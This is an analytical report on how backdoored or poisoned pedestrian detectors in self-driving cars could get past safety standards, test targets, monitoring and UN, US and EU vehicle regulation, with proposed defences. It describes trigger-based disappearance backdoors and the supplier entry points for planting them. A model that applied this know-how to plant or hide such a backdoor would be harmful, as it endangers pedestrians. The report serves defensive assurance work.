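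| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of a whole ADS | Draft scope mentions cybersecurity in general |

ISO 26262 applies when a chip fails and the detector receives a blank image, while ISO 21448 applies when everything works as designed but the detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. According to Borg and colleagues, ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so they left security out of SMIRK's safety case.

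ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to AI. It covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components. A backdoor could count as a systematic error, because the model gives the same kind of wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. Hawkins also lists a more useful requirement, that testing must give confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties". For a carmaker, a backdoor is unintended functionality, so safety engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 already have a reason to look for one, though they have to choose the method themselves.

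The specification also requires the data to have certain properties. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine, including accuracy, completeness, integrity and traceability. An engineer could take "integrity" to cover deliberate changes to labels, or only accidental corruption.

ISO/SAE 21434 is the natural standard for dealing with a malicious supplier. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* lists threat analysis, supplier responsibilities, incident response and updates among its uses. The standard sets out a general process, so it protects training data only if the company's engineers identify poisoned data as a threat. They might not, because security engineers mostly protect networks and update files, while safety engineers hold the datasets and miss rates in which a backdoor might show up, and each group could assume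 the other is handling it.

ISO/TS 5083 covers both subjects. The standards catalogue Genorma describes the 2023 draft as including cybersecurity considerations at every step, and an annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Neither description mentions poisoned data.

A revision could close this gap. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, from ISS, Serbia's standards body, shows that a new part on general requirements entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026. The plan is to add more detailed parts for methods such as machine learning. Work on a separate report on how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, from DIN, Germany's standards body. A poisoned dataset would be a good worked example for that report.

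### SMIRK's claims and results

The central claim of SMIRK's safety case is that the system brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its radar first detects an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second model, part of the "safety cage", compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. If the image also passes some simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

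SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, is limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for such a narrow domain, the safety case needed 34 pieces of documentation under AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning.

The researchers identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A robotaxi company could not reuse that rating, since its cars have no driver.

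SMIRK has 20 data requirements. For example, the images must show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, at every angle and sometimes partly hidden, and every pedestrian must have a correct label. The team met these requirements with 4,928 scripted scenes and eight simulated human figures. It used different figures for training and final testing. Engineers who had not helped develop the model led the final tests on 208,884 images.

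| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The safety cage fixed that, but it also pushed the last figure above the 1% allowed by the written requirement. Borg and colleagues still count that figure as a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3%.

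The cage caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 involved the only adult man in the final test data, a construction worker. The cage had learned what pedestrians look like from three figures in ordinary clothes, so it probably rejected him because of his work clothes. Nobody planted this fault, but it has the same effect as a backdoor triggered by clothing. Once the cage has rejected an object, it also keeps rejecting it in later frames.

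This kind of safeguard can't protect against a disappearance backdoor because it checks only the pedestrians that the detector reports. It can remove a detection but never restore a missing one. An attacker could even put the backdoor in the cage and leave the detector untouched.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenes with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. In another 13 scenes, SMIRK never braked for a cone, cube or other simple shape.

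### The British stop-sign example

Hawkins starts by requiring the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, rarely report one that isn't there, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The example combines these requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must meet this target in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

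There are five data requirements:

- The images must resemble those from the car's own camera.
- The signs must be ones found on UK roads.
- Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- Every type of sign must have the same number of examples.
- The data must include every workable combination of weather, lighting and damage.

The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, so the developers remove signs that the UK doesn't use. They train the people who draw the boxes and check a random sample of their work. Where the data contain too few wet or bright scenes, they use generative AI to add rain and glare.

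People who did not develop the model create the final test set. The chosen model kept its precision at 0.90 or above until artificial haze, used to simulate fog, reached 0.5 on the test's scale. This is the only numerical test result the example gives.

The runtime safeguard also differs from SMIRK's. In the British approach, software can reject an image before it reaches the detector, for instance because the camera is damaged, and this can put the vehicle into a safe state. In SMIRK, a rejection cancels the braking. The British approach is better for a driverless car because a problem with the vision system leads to caution.

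Neither example fully derives its targets. The SMIRK team took its 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in simulation. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles but doesn't state the number. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component.

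Both sets of targets are also loose enough for a detector with a backdoor to meet them. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 carries a certain object and a backdoor makes the detector miss all of them. Without the safety cage, SMIRK's detector would miss about 0.7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, against a limit of 7%. About 0.6% of five-frame sequences would have two or more misses, against a limit of 1%, and the detection rate within 80 metres would be above 95%. The detector would meet all three limits on missed pedestrians even if the trigger were as common in the test data as on real streets.

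### Where a supplier could interfere

| Entry point | SMIRK | British example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Simulator | German roads, plus generated rain, glare and fog |
| Labels | Produced by the simulator | Drawn mostly by hand |
| Starting weights | None, trained from scratch | Taken from a self-driving truck's model |
| Outside software | Simulator, YOLOv5 and an anomaly-detection library | YOLO |

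SMIRK has no labelling contractor and no pretrained model, so it avoids two common entry points for a backdoor. The team chose this design for other reasons and gave security a low priority. A corrupted library could still have affected the training.

The British example is closer to commercial practice and more exposed to backdoors. Hawkins justifies using the truck model's weights because trucks and cars meet similar scenes. That is a reasonable argument about accuracy, but it gives no assurance about who trained the truck's model or on what data. *BadNets* showed that a backdoor can survive retraining on a different country's road signs.

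### Adding a backdoor to the argument

A developer can argue that the risk from a backdoor in a detector is acceptably low, because an attacker would find it hard to plant one, tests would probably reveal it, and the car and the company could limit the harm from any that remained. The developer can't honestly claim to have ruled out a backdoor. The table separates what the standards already contain from proposals that go further. The standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them binding.

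| Step | Already in a standard | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | ISO/PAS 8800 requires a managed dataset lifecycle and links from data requirements to safety requirements | Record who supplied or changed each batch of images, labels and weights |
| Controlled training | ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in training software and tools | Sign the model at every handover and repeat the training independently |
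| Backdoor tests | ISO/PAS 8800 requires confidence in the absence of unintended functionality | Run scans and trigger tests on the installed file |
| Retesting | ISO/PAS 8800 covers revalidation and reapproval after retraining | Repeat the backdoor tests after every change, including compression |
| Separate braking | ISO/PAS 8800 requires sufficient measures against AI errors but leaves the choice to the developer | Add a braking channel that the camera model can't overrule |
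| Staged release | No explicit requirement found | Start with a small fleet and log disagreements between sensors |
| Withdrawal | ISO/PAS 8800 covers responses to risks found in the field, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers incidents and updates | Prepare a replacement model before release |

### Data, labels and training

To support a claim about provenance, the developer needs a record for each batch of data that gives its supplier, date, checksum and every later change. Labels need their own record, because a dishonest contractor may change only the labels. The record should also include any software that labels images. Abbaspour and colleagues describe pipelines in which one model labels the data and another checks the result. A labelling model with a backdoor could leave certain pedestrians without boxes, and the detector would learn to ignore them.

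These records show where data came from but not whether the supplier was honest. They are probably most useful after someone finds a problem, when the company has to work out which other models used the same batch of data.

Different contractors should label the training set and the test set. If one dishonest contractor labels both and omits the same people from each, the detector will miss those people and the test will count the misses as correct. The British example already uses separate people for its test data to keep the evaluation fair. This also gives some protection against poisoned labels, but only if the two groups work for different companies.

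Spot checks help less than they seem to. If one image in 200 has a deliberately missing label, a random sample of 500 images has a 92% chance of including at least one such image. But it would include only two or three on average, and a reviewer could easily mistake those for careless errors. Reviewers should therefore note what each unlabelled person was wearing or carrying, so that someone can look for a pattern across many samples.

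The next claim is that nobody tampered with the model during or after training. A digital signature lets the car confirm that a model file is the one the company approved. The company should require a signature at each handover, from the supplier's delivery to the final compressed file, and the car should refuse to load an unsigned file. The signature has to cover the image-processing software and numerical settings as well as the weights. But a signature can't show that a model is clean, because a supplier can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

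A second team can provide evidence about the training by repeating it on separate computers with the same data, code, settings and random seeds. The two teams' model files should match exactly if the software is set to give repeatable results, which often makes training slower. Comparing the two models' test scores would not be enough.

SMIRK would suit this check well, since scripts generate all its data. The check can detect an intruder's changes to the first training run or its weights, but not poisoned data, because the second team would train the same backdoor into its own copy.

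### Testing the installed file

The developer needs both scans and trigger tests to support the claim that tests would probably reveal a backdoor. A test plan like SMIRK's can include the trigger tests.

SMIRK's plan has six variables, including distance, speed and the pedestrian's appearance, which allow 2,430 combinations. The team aimed to cover every pair of values with 25 scenes, but the listed scenes leave some pairs out, since six human figures and five crossing angles alone make 30 pairs. If a tester added a seventh variable, an object that the pedestrian carries, with 1,000 possible values, covering every pair would take at least 6,000 scenes, because each object would have to appear with each of the six human figures. A single computer could run 6,000 scenes in about 100 hours at one minute per scene.

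A trigger that works 60% of the time would have a 0.4% chance of failing in all six scenes that contain its object. The tester should also run each scene without the object, as in the earlier simulation example.

The tester should also test the detector separately from the safety cage. If ordinary misses in these scenes are as common as in SMIRK's final tests, the detector alone will miss about 11 of the 1,000 objects at least once by chance. With the cage, the system will miss about 180, giving the tester many false leads. The tester should still test the full system, in case the backdoor is in the cage.

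A clean result does not rule out triggers that use objects missing from the list. It also does not rule out triggers that need two objects at once, because the plan tests only one object per scene. An attacker who knew the list could choose an object that is not on it, so the tester should draw the objects from a larger catalogue after the supplier has delivered the model.

All these results apply only to one exact file. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and so makes earlier validation obsolete. A developer therefore can't validate a general model once and rely on that result for every detector built from it. In the British example, good test results for the truck's model would be weak evidence that the stop-sign detector is safe.

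The simplest rule is to repeat the scans and trigger tests whenever the installed file's checksum changes. For a small update, the company might test fewer objects, but it should not skip the tests just because accuracy stayed the same. Even a complete retest could miss a backdoor that activates only after a count reaches a set number, so the plan also needs some long runs without a restart.

### A braking channel the camera can't overrule

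SMIRK brakes only when the radar, the detector, the safety cage and the rules all agree. This keeps ghost braking rare, but it also lets a backdoor in the detector cancel a correct radar warning. Adding more checks that can block braking would make this problem worse.

A separate radar channel could brake for any solid object in the car's path when there is barely enough time to stop, regardless of the camera model's output. For a stationary object, the car must start braking at least v/2a seconds before impact, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h and a deceleration of 7 m/s², that is 1.4 seconds, or 1.9 seconds if the system takes half a second to respond. SMIRK's camera check starts four seconds before impact, so the detector would have about two seconds to confirm a pedestrian before the radar channel acted alone.

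This channel would not need a learned model, so it would have no training data to poison. The evidence for it would come from rerunning the trigger tests with the camera model forced to output no detections. If the car still stops for a stationary pedestrian, a backdoor in the camera model can't prevent it from stopping in that scene.

The main concern is false alarms. Radar also detects harmless objects such as metal road covers, and braking hard for one could cause a rear-end crash. SMIRK's roads are empty, so they would hardly test this. The channel would also act too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out less than 1.9 seconds ahead of the car, though it would still lower the impact speed.

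### Release and withdrawal

A small first release can provide evidence that laboratory tests can't. The most useful record is a log of every object on a collision course that the radar tracked but the camera model never identified. Suppose 100 cars each drive 10 hours a day for 30 days, or 30,000 hours in total. If a pedestrian with the trigger crosses a car's path once every 10,000 hours on average, the fleet has a 95% chance of encountering at least one such pedestrian that month. Someone has to review the log and recognise the pattern. If an attacker keeps the trigger hidden until the full release, the log will contain no evidence of the backdoor.

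The argument's last claim is that the company can remove a bad model quickly. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS focuses mainly on assurance during development, so a safety case modelled on SMIRK's would need extra material to support this claim.

Going back to the previous release may not remove the backdoor if both releases were trained on the same poisoned data. The company should use its provenance records to choose a replacement that was not trained on the suspect batch, and test it in advance. Update systems often block older software because attackers can use it to bring back known flaws, so the company may have to sign the older model again as a new release.

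A rehearsal is the best evidence that the company can withdraw a model from its cars. It could withdraw a harmless test version and measure how long it takes until no car is running it. Cars that are out of contact will change last, so each car needs a limit on how long it may drive without checking that its model is still approved. If there is no clean model to replace the withdrawn one, the cars have to stop.

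### Cost, secrecy and shared data

One objection is that these steps would take too much time and money. SMIRK took two years and produced a large safety case for a single braking function on an empty road, before anyone considered an attacker. The trigger tests above need fairly little additional computing, about 100 hours. Tracing every batch of data would take much more staff time, and a second braking channel would need extra hardware and a long search for false alarms. That channel is easier to justify than the other steps because it would also help with ordinary failures, as Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash suggests.

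Suppliers may also refuse to reveal their data. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of which company had contributed what, even though the system ran only in a simulator. A commercial supplier with valuable data would probably be even more cautious.

An independent assessor could inspect the data in confidence, and the carmaker would receive only a checksum of the dataset when the supplier delivers the model. If a problem appeared later, the assessor could use the checksum to check whether the supplier had swapped the data. The checksum doesn't prove that the supplier trained the model on that dataset, so the assessor would also have to repeat the training. The contract should state who keeps the data and for how long. None of SMIRK's partners volunteered to store its 185 GB of images long-term, and a commercial fleet's dataset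 would be far larger.

The hardest objection is that the two braking channels may not be independent. Even if they come from different companies, they may share a public dataset, a pretrained model or a labelling contractor. Ullrich and colleagues say researchers have not yet worked out how correlated training data or redundant models affect safety. Engineers can measure how often two detectors miss the same pedestrians in ordinary tests, but those tests would not reveal a shared backdoor unless they happened to include its trigger.

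The developer should compare the provenance records of the two channels and treat any shared supplier of data, labels or weights as a possible common cause of failure. If the records are missing or secret, the safety case should not claim that the channels are independent. A rule-based radar channel with no learned model avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it to a second neural network, even though it can't tell a pedestrian from a post.

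## What vehicle regulation requires

SMIRK's developers wrote their safety case by choice, but new UN rules will require one before a manufacturer can sell a self-driving car in many countries. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which have the same technical requirements. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover any automated driving system, including one that can ask a human to take over, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

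### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 enters into force in January 2027, but the GTR has no common start date because it belongs to a different treaty. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, while a UN official quoted by The Korea Herald expected January 2027.

| | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
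| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binding where a country applies it, and other members accept its approvals | A template that each country may or may not adopt |
| Date | 30 January 2027, unless too many members object | Registered on 24 June 2026 |

The notification from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives members six months to object. Regulation 185 fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 members object, or at least 13. That many objections are unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour. An earlier vehicle regulation entered into force on the same timetable, on 23 June 2025, after the United Nations circulated the draft on 23 December 2024.

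The GTR went into a global registry on the day of the vote, according to the session record in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Members who voted for the GTR should now start their own legislative process. A country that decides it can't adopt the GTR must explain why in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

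China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The US had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, and is taking comments until July 2027. Waymo's American fleet therefore has no federal duty to follow the Global Technical Regulation (GTR).

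### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, which sets out the responsibilities and procedures for controlling risk throughout the life of the automated driving system (ADS). An authority audits this system and reviews the safety case. The manufacturer must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its test environments are credible. After release, it must monitor the cars and report significant safety events. Each car must have a data recorder.

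These duties leave much to judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This is probably better for dealing with backdoors, because a supplier could check a malicious model against a published list of tests before delivering it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may also ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests, so an assessor who suspects a backdoor can look for one, but nothing prompts an assessor who hasn't considered the possibility to do so.

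The ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers show this by, for example, comparing the car with data on human drivers or with a description of how a careful driver behaves. A careful driver doesn't overlook a pedestrian because she is carrying a particular bag, so a backdoored car that did so would fail the comparison with a careful driver's behaviour in that scene. It could still pass a comparison of average crash rates, as the section on driving records explains.

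### AI, training data and learning in service

Neither NHTSA's outline of the GTR nor the published summary of the guidance sent to the forum in November 2026 lists training data as a separate subject. The summary doesn't list dataset assessment either, although WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, put forward GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). A reviewer could still ask about data when reviewing the management system or the safety case. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to start.

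A separate UN working group is studying AI in vehicles. According to the proposal to create it, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the group was needed because approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop AI. The group's draft catalogue of April 2026 lists 23 risks, including data poisoning, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK asked the group to add poor management of the AI supply chain and too little independence between developers and testers. Both additions would help an assessor look for a malicious supplier. However, the catalogue is for a reference document, which creates no duties, and American carmakers have asked that it not pre-empt future regulation, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

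A UN paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out gradual learning while cars are on the road. It treats a retrained system as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and have reassessed before sending it out as an update. If authorities enforce this, individual cars won't fine-tune their own detectors, which is the worst case for dormant backdoors.

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026, as described by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would run an audited AI management system covering data, model development and changes, and authorities would not have to repeat the approval for each model update. Auditing data handling would fill a gap, but dropping the repeat approval would be a mistake because an update can activate a dormant backdoor.

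### Cybersecurity and software updates

Two older UN regulations also apply. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run an audited cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks to each vehicle type. Regulation 156 does the same for software updates.

Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists threats that the risk assessment has to consider. Most involve servers, communication links, update procedures and physical connections such as USB ports. Poisoned training data is not on the list, but three entries come close:

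- staff who abuse their access to the company's servers
- someone who manipulates software before the update process begins
- supplied hardware or software that someone has engineered to enable an attack

A pretrained detector with a backdoor fits the last entry well. A batch of deliberately false labels doesn't fit any entry easily, because the carmaker's own engineers train the model on them, using sound software and authorised access. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk", so it must still consider poisoned data. But a company and its assessor could work through the whole list without asking who labelled the training data.

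Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to record the software versions in each vehicle type, keep data for checking that files are intact, and determine whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must contact the authority. These records would be valuable to an investigator, who needs the exact file that was in the car, but they do little to expose a backdoor that was already in the file when the company approved it.

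The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to both regulations in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments deal with software identification, update provisions, the scope of Regulation 155 and the handling of certificates. Its summary does not mention training data.

### A backdoored detector seeks approval

Suppose a carmaker buys a detector that misses any pedestrian carrying a certain rare object. The carmaker fine-tunes and compresses the detector, installs it and applies for approval under Regulation 185.

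| Duty | When it could expose the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Audit of safety management | The auditor asks who supplied the images, labels and starting weights, and the answer raises suspicion |
| Cybersecurity assessment | The company treats its model supplier as a possible attacker and tests the model |
| Safety case review | The reviewer asks for scans and trigger tests of the installed file |
| Simulation, track and road tests | A test pedestrian happens to carry the object |
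| Update rules | A later update leads to new tests that include the object |
| In-service monitoring | The trigger appears on the road and something other than the detector records the miss |

The first two duties may make an attack harder, but they are less likely to reveal one that has succeeded, because a dishonest supplier can produce records that look in order.

Ordinary testing includes the trigger object only by chance. If one pedestrian in 1,000 carries it, a test with 500 independent pedestrian encounters on real roads has a 39% chance of including it. Simulation may be less likely to include it, even with far more scenes, if it uses as few human figures as SMIRK's did.

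The safety case review offers the best chance to catch a backdoor before release, because the reviewer can ask for the trigger tests described in the previous section. The manufacturer may not be able to provide them if it bought the whole ADS and knows little about how the supplier trained it. The UK has considered letting authorities approve an ADS separately from the car. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists independent audits as a benefit, and withheld information and unclear legal responsibility as problems. With a backdoored model, separate approval would at least put the authority in direct contact with the company that holds the training data, though the carmaker might then stop asking questions of its own.

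Monitoring can also miss a backdoor failure. The European Commission tested warning measures on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. But a car that calculates time to collision from its own object list can't calculate it for a pedestrian who isn't on the list. If she gets out of the way, the car will log an uneventful trip. To detect the near miss, the car would have to calculate the measures from lidar or radar tracks instead.

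The Commission has also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, and a formal process for using monitoring results to trigger a review of the approval. Both would help once somebody found a backdoor. They are candidates for the next phase of UN work, with drafts due by January 2029.

### What the recorder could show after a crash

The recorder, officially called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, works somewhat like an aircraft's black box. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes time-stamped entries that help investigators reconstruct what the system did, including when it braked or signalled. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an April 2026 correction to the draft GTR also made camera images mandatory for the seven seconds before and after a triggering event.

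Seven seconds is enough to cover the approach to most pedestrian crashes, including the whole sequence in the Tempe crash. A car at 50 km/h travels 97 metres in that time.

A crash has to trigger the recording, though, and hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car. By a simple momentum calculation, a two-tonne car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 50 km/h loses less than 2 km/h from the impact itself. A speed change of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds triggers ordinary event recorders under Regulation 160, so for pedestrians they rely on other signals, such as the release of a bonnet that lifts to cushion the impact. The UK's October 2026 list of drafting problems in the new ADS rules includes inconsistent definitions of these pedestrian-protection systems. The definitions deserve fixing early, because the images matter most in crashes where the vision system missed a pedestrian.

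With the images, an investigator could go a long way:

1. Check whether the pedestrian was plainly visible and whether the car braked.
2. Use the update records to find the exact model file, and run the images through it.
3. If the model misses her again, remove objects from the scene one at a time and see whether she reappears in the output.
4. Repeat the test with the suspected object in other scenes, and with a comparable model from another source.

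The first step can't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary missed detection, or a detector fault from a planning fault. The third and fourth steps can provide strong evidence that one object causes the failure, but not that someone planted the response. To show that, the investigator would need the training data and its provenance, which the recorder doesn't store.

A model may still have a backdoor even if it detects the pedestrian in a replay. The stored images may be more compressed than those the detector received, which could weaken the trigger. The car may also have been running a different subnetwork, or a count may have reached its limit, and a replay on a freshly started model would reproduce these conditions only if the car had logged them. Replay is even harder for end-to-end systems. A Japanese paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists poor reproducibility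 and difficulty finding the root cause of accidents among its concerns about these systems.

Several crashes reveal much more about the trigger than one does. Suppose the first scene contains 50 objects and features that could be the trigger, and each unrelated one has a 10% chance of appearing in any other scene. After two more crashes with the same cause, only about 0.5 unrelated candidates would remain on average, along with the real trigger. An authority can compare crashes this way only if it collects recordings from the whole fleet and the investigators of each crash know about the others.

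### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that regulates suppliers rather than the model itself. The rule took effect that March and, as issued, bans passenger vehicles from model year 2027 onwards if the software for their ADS or their wireless connections comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers must declare that they comply and keep supporting records for ten years.

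The ban is a reasonable response to one threat, a government that orders a supplier to plant a backdoor and keep quiet. It works even if no scanner can find the backdoor. But it also excludes honest suppliers, and it does not protect against an American insider, a contractor in a third country or an intruder.

The rule fits software better than machine learning. Images and labels are not software in the usual sense, so a detector trained in California on labels from a Chinese contractor may well fall outside the ban. Open-source software is exempt unless a company has modified it for proprietary use without sharing the result. It is unclear how that exemption applies to a pretrained model whose weights are free to download but whose training data is secret. A carmaker could therefore comply in good faith and still use outsourced labels and pretrained models, two common entry points for a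 backdoor.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. It describes model poisoning as manipulation of pretrained components used in training. These terms cover deliberately false labels and a pretrained model that already contains a backdoor, neither of which Regulation 155's threat list names.

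Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars. Vehicles belong to a group of products that already have their own EU approval laws, and Article 2 exempts that group from most of the Act's requirements. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend the vehicle laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Until it does, a carmaker that fails to check a detector for poisoned data does not violate Article 15.

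An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes little direct difference to carmakers, because Article 15 was never going to apply to them on those dates. The Commission could add to EU vehicle approval a duty to guard against poisoned data and models, or press for one in the next phase of Regulation 185, which would also cover Japan and South Korea.
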